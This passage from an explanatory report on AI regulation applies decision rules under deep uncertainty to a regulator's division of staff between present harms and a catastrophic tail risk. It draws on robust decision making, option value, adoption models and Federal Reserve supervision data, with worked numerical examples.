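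Sunstein recommends comparing how much an option improves the worst case with how much the regulator would give up by choosing it. The regulator can often do this without probabilities. In the worked example, moving the first 77 staff-years from the present harm to the tail risk reduces the largest possible loss by $7,363 million and costs $419 million if the probability turns out to be 0.01%. By his test, that is clearly worth doing. Moving the last 23 reduces the largest possible loss by another $419 million and costs $360 million at the low probability, so the case for it is much weaker. Sunstein thinks decision theory cannot settle choices this close and people have to use their judgment.

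## Finding a division that holds up under many assumptions

Under the worst-case and regret rules, a regulator calculates one best division of its staff. In robust decision making, the regulator starts with a proposed division and looks for the assumptions under which it does badly. RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, developed this method for decisions under deep uncertainty.

### How the method works

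*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts the method with the usual approach, in which analysts forecast the future and then recommend the best response to it. People may spend their time arguing about the forecast instead of choosing a plan, and if they trust a forecast that turns out to be wrong, the plan may fail.

In robust decision making, decision makers and the people affected begin by agreeing on their goals, the available options and the facts they are unsure of. Analysts then run a proposed plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of assumptions each time. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes. They amend the plan to deal with those conditions, weigh the amendment's benefits against its drawbacks, and test the new version in the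 same way. The process ends when the participants accept the failures that remain.

Each run of the model shows what follows from one set of assumptions, so nobody has to believe that any run is a forecast. People who disagree about the future can use the same results to work out what they would have to believe to reject the plan.

### A water plan in southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies wholesale water and treats sewage in a fast-growing part of southern California. Its 2005 plan was to meet rising demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change, and in 2007 RAND helped the agency test it.

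The analysts varied six uncertain factors, including the climate, the future cost of imported water and the agency's ability to meet its own recycling targets. They simulated the plan up to 2030 in 200 cases. The agency counted a case as a failure if the plan and any water shortages together cost at least 20% more than its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

The plan generally met its cost goal unless three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of rain seeping into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency therefore knew which combination to prepare for without having to decide how likely climate change was to produce it.

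RAND then tested amendments. In one, the agency took the same early steps but compared projected supply with projected demand every five years, and acted if the gap passed a set threshold. This cut the failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and storage of surplus water for dry years cut them to 25, and the agency chose this version. Doing everything on the list at once would have removed almost all the failures, but it was the hardest option to carry out.

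These are modeled improvements, reported by Lempert and colleagues, who include the method's developers. The case is good evidence that the method can find a weakness that planning around a single forecast would miss, but weaker evidence that the agency's customers will pay less for water.

### Testing the worked example

Suppose the regulator with 100 staff-years proposes to split them evenly between the present harm and the tail risk, which is the best division if the yearly probability of catastrophe is 0.1%. It tests the split against five probabilities from 0.01% to 1%. It is also unsure how much its staff can do about the catastrophe, so it tests each probability twice, once with tail-risk work as effective as assumed so far and once with it a tenth as effective. The lower effectiveness changes the 50 in the formula's tail-risk exponent to 500.

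The regulator decides that a division fails if its regret exceeds $600 million a year. The table shows the regret, in millions of dollars, of the even split and of the division selected earlier using the regret rule.

| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Even split, tail work as assumed | 23 / 77, tail work as assumed | Even split, tail work a tenth as effective | 23 / 77, tail work a tenth as effective |
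|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 169 | 419 | 223 | 483 |
| 0.03% | 75 | 294 | 204 | 454 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 111 | 137 | 354 |
| 0.3% | 197 | 0 | 13 | 134 |
| 1% | 1,693 | 419 | 245 | 32 |

The even split fails one of the ten tests. As with the water plan, it fails only when two conditions both hold: the catastrophe is likely and the staff are good at preventing it. If the work is as effective as assumed, the split fails once the probability of catastrophe passes about 0.52%. The regulator can fix this by moving staff to the tail risk, and the division with 77 staff-years there passes all ten tests.

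Many other divisions pass too. If tail-risk work is as effective as assumed, any tail share from about 72 to 90 staff-years keeps regret at or below $600 million across the range of probabilities. The share must lie between 72 and 85 to pass in all ten cases. The regret rule gives one point in this band, but a regulator that knows the whole band can choose within it for other reasons, such as which specialists it can hire or how large a team it needs for a competent test.

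The next step is to look for new assumptions under which the amended division fails. Suppose fraud costs $2 billion a year instead of $1 billion. The regret of the 77 plan then reaches $913 million if the catastrophe has a probability of 0.01%, or $978 million if tail-risk work is also a tenth as effective. The regulator can count fraud losses, so it could plan to move 16 people back to fraud if losses reach $2 billion. That lowers the largest regret to about $580 million if tail-risk work is as effective as assumed, and to about $635 million if it is a tenth as effective. The second figure is slightly over the limit, and with fraud at $2 billion no fixed division passes every test. The regulator would have to accept that failure or find out more about how effective its tail-risk work is.

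### Effectiveness can matter as much as probability

Under the expected value rule, if the probability starts at 0.1%, a tenfold drop in either probability or effectiveness moves all 50 tail-risk staff to the present harm.

At higher probabilities, the best division still includes some staff for the tail risk. At 0.215%, its best share falls from 69 staff-years to 21, and at 0.505% it falls from about 90 to 60. At 1% it falls only from 100 to 91, because the expected loss is so large that even slow work on it is worthwhile. However, 100 staff-years would remove only 18% of the danger instead of 86%.

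Two officials could therefore agree that a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance each year and still recommend opposite budgets, if one thinks inspectors can find the dangerous faults in a model and the other thinks they mostly cannot. Testing the regulator's own work, for example by planting faults and counting how many its inspectors find, might settle their disagreement, but more forecasting would not.

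### What a floor costs

The same calculations show how a guaranteed minimum of work on the present harm, which some people support on the grounds that present victims have a claim to protection, affects the largest regret. If the regulator promises to halve the present harm, that takes about 35 staff-years (34.7 before rounding) and leaves 65 for the tail risk. The largest regret is then $853 million, which occurs if the probability is 1%, compared with $419 million under the regret rule without the guarantee.

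The amount the floor adds to the expected loss depends on the true probability. Below about 0.185% it adds nothing, because the expected value rule would already put at least as many people on the present harm as the floor requires. At 0.215% it adds only about $3 million a year, and at 0.505% about $213 million. The floor can also reduce regret, the regulator's own measure. If the probability is 0.01%, regret is $292 million with the floor, compared with $419 million for the division that the regret rule chooses.

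A smaller floor of up to 28 staff-years for the present harm fits within the $600 million limit and is enough to remove 43% of that harm. Removing half would require the regulator to accept a higher limit, and the figures show how much higher.

### Optimising against the worst probability distribution

Economists and engineers use "robust" in another sense as well, for methods that calculate a single best choice from a set of probability distributions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey this field. Its basic problem is

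min over x in X of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)]

Here x is a decision, such as a division of staff, from the set X of available decisions. Z stands for the unknown facts, and ℓ(x, Z) is the loss if the regulator chooses x and the facts are Z. P is one probability distribution for those facts, E_P gives the average loss if P is correct, and 𝒫 is the set of distributions that the evidence allows. The regulator finds the largest average loss that each division could have under any distribution in 𝒫, then chooses the division for which that loss is smallest.

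The method lies between two rules that the regulator has already tried. It is the same as the expected value rule when the set contains a single distribution, and the same as the worst-case rule when the set contains every distribution over the possible facts. Kuhn and colleagues explain that researchers developed the method because planning for the worst outcome can be too cautious, while relying on one distribution ignores the chance that the distribution is wrong.

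In the worked example, the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability of catastrophe, so only the highest average probability in the set matters. If the regulator allows any beliefs about the probability that average between 0.05% and 0.3%, it acts as if the probability were 0.3% and puts about 77 people on the tail risk. If it raises the upper limit to 0.74%, it puts everyone there. The choice of set therefore determines the division, much as the choice of worst case did.

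Analysts often build the set around a reference distribution estimated from past data and include every distribution within a certain distance of it. As data accumulate, they can shrink that distance until the set contains little besides the reference distribution. This method suits fraud, where records grow every month, but the regulator has no data for shrinking the set when a catastrophe has never happened.

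Kuhn and colleagues relate distributionally robust optimisation to the work of the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who adapted robust control to economic policy. Robust control is a branch of engineering concerned with keeping a system working when its parameters change. Hansen and Sargent design policies that perform well across a range of possible errors in the economist's model. Both approaches are useful when a planner can write down the set of plausible errors and wants a single policy. Robust decision making gives a less definite answer, but it describes the conditions under which each policy fails, so participants can argue about those conditions or change the plan.

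### How far AI policy has used it

The fullest published application of this approach to AI is *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study that tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of scenarios. The scenarios varied the speed of automation, the productivity gains and how much production tasks depend on one another. All the best packages included strong incentives for improving processes that are already automated, whether the goal was growth or limiting inequality. The study covers taxes, subsidies and similar policies, not how a regulator should divide its staff.

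Other work recommends the approach without running a model. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI developers' safety policies focus on preventing failures and cover too little of what happens after one. He proposes a public register where developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned responses to a shared set of scenarios. Officials could then look for gaps before a crisis, such as two organisations that each expect the other to act. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls for rules that hold up across several possible paths of AI progress to 2030, and *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes simulation as one of the most underused tools in AI governance.

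In July 2026 the nonprofit Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust brought 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations to Washington. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, they mapped two very different futures and looked for steps worth taking in 2026 under either one. This resembles the first stage of robust decision making, but two futures are too few to show which combination of conditions would make a step fail; finding one failure in the example above took ten cases.

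### Do the probabilities come back in?

Philosophers have questioned whether the method avoids probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine the advice to choose a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. If "a wide range" means the largest number of futures, a planner who counts them treats each as equally likely. An early account of robustness made this explicit in 1972. Its measure ranks plans as if every future had the same probability and each result scored 1 if acceptable and 0 if not. Sytsma's study comes close to this by defining robustness as the probability of achieving the desired outcome across scenarios.

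In the worked example, the share of test cases that the even split passes depends on how the regulator spaces them. If tail-risk work is as effective as assumed, the split fails when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.52%. It passes in about 51% of cases if they are spaced evenly between 0.01% and 1%, but in about 86% if they are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The evidence about AI is the same in both calculations. The same choice of scale caused the earlier disagreement over how to average the range.

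Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the objection may be answerable. In the example, a regulator can avoid most of the problem by not counting cases. The division with 77 staff-years on the tail risk passes at every probability in the range, so its result does not depend on how the cases are spaced. When no plan passes everywhere, the regulator can report the conditions under which a plan fails, such as "above 0.52%, if the work is effective", and ask officials whether they find those conditions believable. Officials will use probabilities to answer, but openly and only for the conditions that affect the decision.

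RAND's study of American terrorism insurance shows the value of testing a policy under many assumptions. In 2007 Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee that covered insurers against very large attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of a large attack and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. Under almost any other assumption about that share, the guarantee saved money, and Congress renewed it.

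The pass mark is harder to defend than the list of cases. Mogensen and Thorstad find no guidance in the method on how small a regret must be to count as small, so presumably the decision-makers have to choose. In the worked example, if tail-risk work is as effective as assumed, no division passes a limit of $400 million. At $500 million, a division passes if it gives the tail risk between 75 and 83 staff-years. At $800 million, the range widens to between 67 and 100, so the regulator could abandon work on fraud and still pass.

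The best division also depends on the unit of regret. If the regulator measures regret as a percentage of the lowest loss it could have achieved, instead of in dollars, the even split is best. Its loss is at most 72% above the lowest possible, while the 77 plan's loss can be 178% above it. The dollar measure gives more weight to mistakes when the catastrophe is likely, because the sums are larger. Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin*, report the same problem in water planning, where the policy that looks most robust can change with the measure.

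The regulator should therefore fix the unit and the limit before it sees any results, and publish how the answer changes under other choices. Otherwise an official who wants a particular division can pick the limit that allows it. Mogensen and Thorstad add that nobody can yet say whether the method leads to better long-term decisions, because the plans it produced are too recent. Existing evaluations cover how decision-makers use and perceive the method's tools, not how their decisions turn out.

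## Holding staff in reserve and paying for information

The staff allocations so far cover one year and use only what the regulator knows at the start. A regulator can also assign people to find out more and keep some staff free to act on what they learn. This gives it a real option, which uses resources now and may never produce a benefit, so the regulator needs a way to estimate its value.

### What an open choice is worth

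The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the basic idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Henry reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) while studying a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both papers, planners who replace an uncertain future benefit with its average take the irreversible step too often, even if they do not mind risk.

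Suppose, with invented figures, that the road is worth €30 million in each of two periods. The forest is worth €10 million in the first period and, with equal chance, either nothing or €80 million in the second. Building now brings €60 million, while keeping the forest for both periods brings €50 million on average, so a planner comparing only these two options would build. But if the planner will learn the forest's value before the second period, they can keep the forest now and build later if it proves worthless. That brings 10 + ½ × 30 + ½ × 80, or €65 million on average, which is €5 million more than building now.

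In this example, news about the forest is worth €15 million while the forest stands and nothing once it is gone. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, define option value as this difference, the value of later information after one choice minus its value after the other.

Option value disappears if the planner will learn nothing more, or if no plausible news would change the decision. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

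### Irreversible rules and irreversible harms

Protection can be irreversible, just as harm can, so irreversibility does not always favour protection. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes two opposing effects. If a rule makes power companies install long-lived equipment, the money cannot be recovered, so the chance that the pollution will turn out to be nearly harmless is a reason to delay the rule. If the pollution stays in the air for many decades, a stricter rule later cannot remove it, so the chance that it will turn out to be worse than expected is a reason to act early.

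Fisher and Hanemann studied cases in which doing nothing is the irreversible choice. For example, sewage feeds algae in a lake, and the trout population declines. If the authority builds a treatment plant too late, another species may have replaced the trout, and the trout may never return. If it builds the plant and later finds that the lake was safe, it can let the pollution resume.

A detailed rule on hiring programs is hard to undo once companies have rebuilt their software to comply, so an AI regulator has reason to audit the programs before settling the rule's details. Releasing a model for anyone to download is also hard to undo, because nobody can recall the copies. If the model might help someone make a pathogen, the regulator has good reason to test its safeguards before release, even though the test may prove unnecessary.

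When both effects are present, theory does not show which is larger. Pindyck reviewed studies of climate policy and found that those that left out catastrophes gave some support for moving slowly. Those that included catastrophes supported earlier and stricter cuts, but only if the chance of disaster depended strongly on emissions, and they mostly assumed the disasters instead of inferring them from data. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, adds that political inflexibility can make a policy hard to reverse, and that this and sunk costs often outweigh irreversible damage. The balance is easier to judge for staff than for rules, because a regulator that moves five inspectors to a tail risk can move them back next year, so it can act early without giving up much flexibility.

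### A two-year case

Suppose the regulator in the one-year example knows that the yearly probability of catastrophe is either 0.01% or 1%, and that the two are equally likely. In year one it can assign 10 of its 100 staff-years to finding out which. In year two it can divide its staff again.

Without an answer, the regulator uses the average probability, 0.505%, and puts 9.5 staff-years on the present harm and 90.5 on the tail risk. With an answer, it puts everyone on the present harm if the probability is 0.01% and everyone on the tail risk if it is 1%. The table shows the expected loss in year two, in millions of dollars.

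| True probability | Loss without an answer | Loss with an answer | Gain from knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 843 | 235 | 608 |
| 1% | 2,464 | 2,353 | 110 |
| Average | 1,653 | 1,294 | 359 |

Knowing the answer is worth $359 million on average. However, the ten people doing the research could otherwise have been reducing harm in year one. With 90 staff-years left for that work, the lowest expected loss in year one rises by $174 million, from $1,653 million to $1,827 million. The research is therefore worthwhile if its chance of giving an answer exceeds 174 ÷ 359, about 48%.

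Most of the gain from research comes from finding that the danger is small. The regulator already has 90 people on the tail risk when it doesn't know how large the danger is, so learning that it is large would move fewer than ten more there. Learning that it is small would free the 90 to work on the present harm. In this example, the present harm's victims benefit most from the research, although people who worry about catastrophe often ask for it.

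If the regulator cannot move its staff, the answer is worth nothing. If it can move only 20 people, the answer is worth $187 million, and the research needs a 93% chance of success to justify its cost. A study that is right 80% of the time, whichever probability is true, is worth only $80 million, less than it costs, while one that is right 95% of the time is worth $226 million. An answer that stays valid for three years lowers the required chance of success to about 16%, because the regulator benefits from it three times. Answers about AI may not last that long, since each new model can change the danger.

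Ten people working for a year are unlikely to settle a hundredfold disagreement about the chance of catastrophe. They could more plausibly measure how well the regulator's own inspectors find planted faults, which also affects the best division of attention. This kind of work can reduce the regulator's ignorance, whereas Manski's split limits the losses that result from it.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate very powerful AI. They reason that the stakes justify a measure even if it has a 95% chance of being wasted. They count the cost in taxpayers' money, which suits a parliament that can raise the budget. A regulator with a fixed staff must also count the harm it fails to prevent this year, which was $174 million in the example.

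### How fast AI should spread

Economists have used similar reasoning to ask how quickly society should adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may cause a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it.

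In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be stuck with it, with damage of one to five times their output. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, which by the model's formula falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. On the best path, adoption starts slowly and speeds up, finishing in about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption is slower when growth is faster because the damage grows with the technology's power, while a short delay gives up little when the future gains are so large.

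Real adoption has been much faster. Gans (2024) reports in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Acemoglu and Lensman expect private firms to adopt the technology too fast because firms bear only part of the damage. They suggest keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

Their model assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans assumes instead that harm shows up only when the technology is used, and that wider use makes it easier to detect. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his paper, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

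Suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 4 in each if it is harmful. A planner puts the chance of harm at 30% and counts the second period at 90% of the first. Adopting AI for one period loses 0.2 on average, so without learning the planner would refuse. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful. If society can then withdraw it, the second period adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 1, or 0.63, and adopting everywhere at once becomes the best choice. Learning raises the highest acceptable chance of harm from 25% to 39%. (The formula printed in Gans's paper has a wrong sign and would give 61%.)

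If society cannot withdraw AI, the same planner should not adopt it at all. A planner who put the chance of harm at 26% would adopt AI in about half of its uses, instead of none, to learn from them. One who put it at 20% would start with about two-thirds of uses instead of all. Gans's results depend on how people learn and whether adoption is reversible. In the table, optimists are planners who would adopt AI even if they expected to learn nothing more.

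| | Harm appears only in use | Tests can find harm before use |
|---|---|---|
| Society can withdraw AI | Everyone adopts sooner | Learning changes nothing at first |
| Society cannot withdraw AI | Optimists slow down; some pessimists start | Optimists slow down; pessimists still wait |

For a regulator, these differences exist between harms as much as between economists. Biased hiring programs mostly fit the top left of the table, because bias against real applicants shows up once a program is in use, and an employer can stop using it. The regulator can allow such programs and measure their results closely. Help with pathogens belongs on the right, because testers can look for it before release, and waiting to learn about it from use could mean finding out through an epidemic. If the model can be downloaded, this harm also belongs in the bottom row.

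Neither model covers a company that knows more than its regulator. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a developer that learns privately about its technology and wants to go further than the regulator would like. The regulator doesn't know what the developer may learn, so it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. That policy charges a fixed fee for taking part and lets the developer experiment freely up to a hard cap. The cap protects against weak optimism, in which each month without a disaster makes the developer just confident enough to continue, although the regulator would stop if it held the same beliefs. Without a cap, the damage from this can be unlimited. The cap should move only when the regulator itself learns something.

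*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from waiting. With both, the best policy is a limit on how far a developer can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. The limit follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. Of the policies with the best worst-case result, it is the only one the regulator would still want to follow later, whatever the developer had done in the meantime, so developers have less reason to expect the regulator to give way.

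These guarantees hold whatever the developer knows and wants, but they depend on the regulator's own starting probability that the technology is harmful. A regulator that starts from the sceptics' estimate would set very different limits from one that starts from the worried experts' estimate, and both sets of limits would count as "robust". Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Few regulators have the power to cap the speed of AI development, but the models still suggest that staff-years are useful for tests and reports, since a limit that moves only with the regulator's own knowledge will be no better than the tests and reports behind it.

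### Flexible staff, standby contracts and monitoring

A regulator can make its staff easier to move by hiring people with general skills, such as investigators, statisticians and project managers, who can work on fraud one year and on model safeguards the next. They may achieve less than specialists. In the two-year case, if the research gives an answer, a fully movable staff could be about a fifth less effective in year two and still achieve as much as specialists who cannot move. If the research fails, the regulator is worse off for having hired generalists. Some tests also need biologists who cannot be replaced at short notice, so a mixed staff makes more sense than a wholly general one.

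The regulator can also keep some staff in reserve. At a probability of 0.505%, leaving five people idle would add about $85 million a year to the expected loss in the worked example. This increase falls by about half if they do work that is half as useful but easy to interrupt, such as random audits or repeat tests of companies the regulator has already inspected. Unlike a floor, this reserve does not tie people to one harm.

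A standby contract gives the regulator the right to call on outside experts quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten specialists cost €2 million a year to employ. A laboratory offers to keep ten available for €300,000 a year, plus the full €2 million in any year the regulator uses them. The contract is cheaper unless the regulator expects to need them in more than 85% of years. But the laboratory may also work for AI developers, and in an emergency every country may call the same experts. The regulator should ask who else holds such a contract and run an unannounced drill each year.

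Others propose building capacity in the private sector. Gans describes a plan by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which governments set required results, such as a limit on fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the regulators' services. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) again proposes such markets. Gans sees these markets as insurance against harms that emerge later, but he concedes that companies could capture the private regulators they pay.

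Regulators spend less on monitoring if companies supply the information. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock want reporting to start early, because agencies need years to recruit experts and learn to handle secret information. The regulator must also budget staff time for reading the reports, or it will collect warnings that nobody acts on. Some governments are paying for information directly. According to LawAI (2026), the institute that Winter directs, Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up its own AI security institute.

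### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a written commitment to act if a measurement passes a threshold. Winter and Bullock recommend this kind of rule for companies, and a regulator can apply the same idea to its own staff. The table shows four triggers, with invented thresholds, for a regulator that has assigned most of its people to the tail risk.

| What staff measure | When | Threshold | What happens |
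|---|---|---|---|
| Hours an expert needs to defeat a model's safeguards | Each major release | Fewer than 20 | Ten people move to the tail risk |
| Near misses that companies report | Monthly | Three in a quarter | The standby contract starts |
| Planted faults that inspectors find | Yearly | A tenth of the number assumed | Thirty people leave the tail risk |
| Fraud losses | Quarterly | $2 billion a year | Sixteen people move to fraud |

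The last two triggers take people away from the tail risk. In the two-year case, good news was worth more than bad, so a regulator whose triggers respond only to alarm, adding staff to a danger but never removing them, loses most of the value of learning about it.

The best measurements change before the harm happens. Fisher and Hanemann suggest studying changes low in a lake's food chain, such as in algae, as an early sign of changes in the fish. Similarly, the time needed to defeat a model's safeguards can fall long before anyone uses the model in an attack. An input such as training cost is easier to measure but can become a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that this threshold made sense when legislators passed the bill in the summer of 2024.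 By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for its leading system.

### How reserves and triggers fail

A trigger is useless if nobody checks the measurement. If staff check once a year, the regulator will learn that a threshold has been passed six months after the fact on average, which is long enough for several new models to appear. Checks can also lapse by accident, for example when the responsible official leaves. Managers should therefore assign each trigger a person to check it, a deputy and a date. That person should not belong to the team that would lose staff. Managers can also agree that the staff will move automatically unless the head of the agency refuses in writing, so that the plan goes ahead if nobody acts.

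Managers are likely to raid a reserve, because its staff look idle and urgent cases have identifiable victims. Suppose the research in the two-year case has a 60% chance of producing an answer if managers leave it alone, but there is a 30% chance that they pull the team out shortly before it finishes. The chance of an answer falls to 42%, below the 48% needed to justify the research, so the regulator should not have started it. The pressure to raid probably grows with each quiet year, much like the weak optimism that Koh and Sanguanmoo describe in developers. Managers can agree in advance which emergencies justify using the reserve and when borrowed staff must return. They should also record every raid. If they raid the reserve every year, the regulator needs more permanent staff for ordinary cases.

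Waiting to write a rule is useful only if the regulator can still finish it in time. Suppose that drafting, consultation and approval take 18 months, and that a dangerous ability spreads from one developer to many within 12. A regulator that waits for clear evidence will be late, even if its trigger works perfectly. It can shorten the delay by drafting and consulting on the rule beforehand, leaving only the numbers and the starting date open. Staff can work on such drafts in quiet periods, and if nobody needs the rule, they lose only that time.

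The law can also slow a regulator down by fixing definitions that only legislators can change. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission update many of its details, but Winter and Bullock point out that its strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models, not companies. It is not always clear when a modified model counts as a new one, and the Commission cannot solve this by switching to a company-based definition. Winter and Bullock would let agencies define which models or companies a law covers, since an agency can revise a definition faster than a parliament can pass a new act. They accept that this would give unelected officials more power over an important technology, and would limit the scope of that power and keep it under political oversight.

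## Checking a division against its results: evidence from bank supervision

How a regulator divides its staff implies how much weight it gives each harm, whichever rule it used, and anyone who can see the hours can work out those weights. Suppose the regulator in the worked example assigns 80 staff-years to the present harm and 20 to the tail risk. Under the expected value rule, that division is best only if the expected tail loss is about $301 million a year, which means a 0.03% probability of catastrophe. If the regulator's own register lists that probability as 0.1%, the regulator is counting a dollar of catastrophic loss as about 30 cents.

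This calculation requires an estimate of what an hour of work achieves. If tail-risk work is only a tenth as effective as assumed, the same division of hours is consistent with a catastrophe probability of about 0.21%. A regulator that puts the probability at 0.1% is then giving catastrophe about twice its normal weight. Economists have estimated both the effect of an hour and the implied weights for American bank supervisors.

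### Supervisors' hours at the Federal Reserve

Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, analyzed the time records of Federal Reserve staff from 1998 to 2014. The records cover about 770 bank holding companies (firms that own banks) with assets of at least $1 billion each. These companies received an average of about 1,500 hours of supervision a year. Those with assets of $10 billion or more averaged almost 7,000 hours, and the rest about 300.

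Supervisors rate each company from 1 (safest) to 5 (worst). The study's main outcome is "severe stress" in the following year, meaning the company fails or is rated 4 or 5. This happened in 5.3% of cases.

Each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks supervises the companies in its own district with its own staff. The economists assumed that each one divides a fixed number of hours so as to minimise

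the sum over all banks of (weight × probability of distress)

At the best division, the following holds for every bank in the district:

weight × fall in probability from one more hour = shadow price of an hour

The shadow price of an hour is the same for all the district's banks, so if one more hour achieves less at one bank than at another, the supervisors are implicitly giving more weight to distress at the first. Suppose one more hour would lower the probability of distress by 0.01 percentage points at bank A and by 0.02 at bank B. If the supervisors leave their hours as they are, they are acting as if distress at A were twice as bad as distress at B.

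### Separating the effect of hours from the choice of banks

Supervisors spend more time on banks they are worried about, so a plain comparison shows no benefit from supervision. Controlling for ratings does not solve this, because supervisors learn more about a bank after they rate it. Eisenbach and colleagues had no lottery like the one for workplace inspections, so they looked for factors that could change a bank's supervisory hours but were unrelated to its own risk.

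One reason is the workload in the rest of the district. If the other banks there are large or troubled, supervisors have less time for this one. Another is a bank's size rank within its district. The largest banks in each district receive about 86% more hours than similar banks that are not among the largest in theirs. The last is the examination schedule. Small, simple, well-rated banks need an examination only every two years, so their hours drop in the year after one.

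The economists' estimate, which uses all three sources of variation, implies that doubling a bank's supervisory hours lowers its probability of severe stress by about 1.6 percentage points, nearly a third of the 5.3% average. They report 2.3 points for a doubling, but their model measures hours on a logarithmic scale, on which 2.3 points correspond to multiplying hours by about 2.7. The effect is close to zero at the safest banks and about 8 points at the riskiest.

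Each source of variation also gives a similar answer when used alone, although they concern different kinds of bank. The measure of severe stress depends partly on supervisors' own ratings, which extra hours might change without making the bank safer. But results for low profits, which supervisors do not decide, are in the same direction. Results for outright failure, the rarest outcome, are less reliable even with 17 years of records. Doubling hours is estimated to reduce the chance of failure by about 1 percentage point, but the average chance is only 0.5%, so the estimate cannot apply to a typical bank.

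### The weights that the hours imply

Large banks are cheaper to supervise for their size. To get the same result at a bank that is 10% larger, supervisors need only about 6% more hours. In practice they give it almost 10% more. The economists infer that supervisors care more than proportionally about large banks, and their formula separates the two effects:

response of hours to size = π × (response needed for the same result) + (1 − π) × (response of the weight)

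Here π is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the probability of distress and the effect of supervision. For severe stress, the figures are 0.96 = ⅓ × 0.52 + ⅔ × 1.18. If the weight rises by 1.18% for each 1% increase in size, a bank ten times as large gets about 15 times the weight.

The supervisors also gave risky banks less weight than safe ones. Banks rated 4 or 5 received more than three times the hours of banks rated 1, but equal weights would have given them even more. The economists estimate that this difference in weights weakened the response to risk by about 30%. Supervisors may have exaggerated very small probabilities at safe banks, or underestimated the danger at troubled ones. The weights also reflect laws and guidance, so they may not match what any supervisor believed.

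### How much more staff would have helped

After the 2008 financial crisis the Federal Reserve slowly increased its supervisory staff by about half. The banks it oversaw had become riskier, and it had taken on new ones such as Goldman Sachs. The shadow price of a supervisory hour, meaning the value of one more hour, rose by more than 50% between 2006 and 2009 and did not return to its earlier level until 2014. If the Federal Reserve had started 2007 with its 2014 staff, bank distress would have been about 10% lower during the crisis and the years after it.

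Eisenbach and colleagues also estimate that a 1% increase in supervision would prevent about $270 million a year in bankruptcy costs and cost $47 million, including matching increases at two other agencies. They apply the average bank's benefit to all bank assets, although most assets belong to large banks, which benefit less. In the simulation of earlier hiring, failures fell about half as much when weighted by assets. Even half the estimated benefit would be about three times the cost.

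### Why moving effort to large banks could still be right

After 2008 supervisors moved their attention towards large banks. Allowing for size and risk, hours rose by about 90% at banks with assets of $10 billion or more and fell by over 20% at smaller ones. The study simulates what would have happened without the shift:

| Change in probability of severe stress if the shift had not happened | Percentage points |
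|---|---|
| Large banks | +0.12 |
| Small banks | −1.10 |
| All banks, counted equally | −0.88 |
| All banks, weighted by assets | −0.02 |

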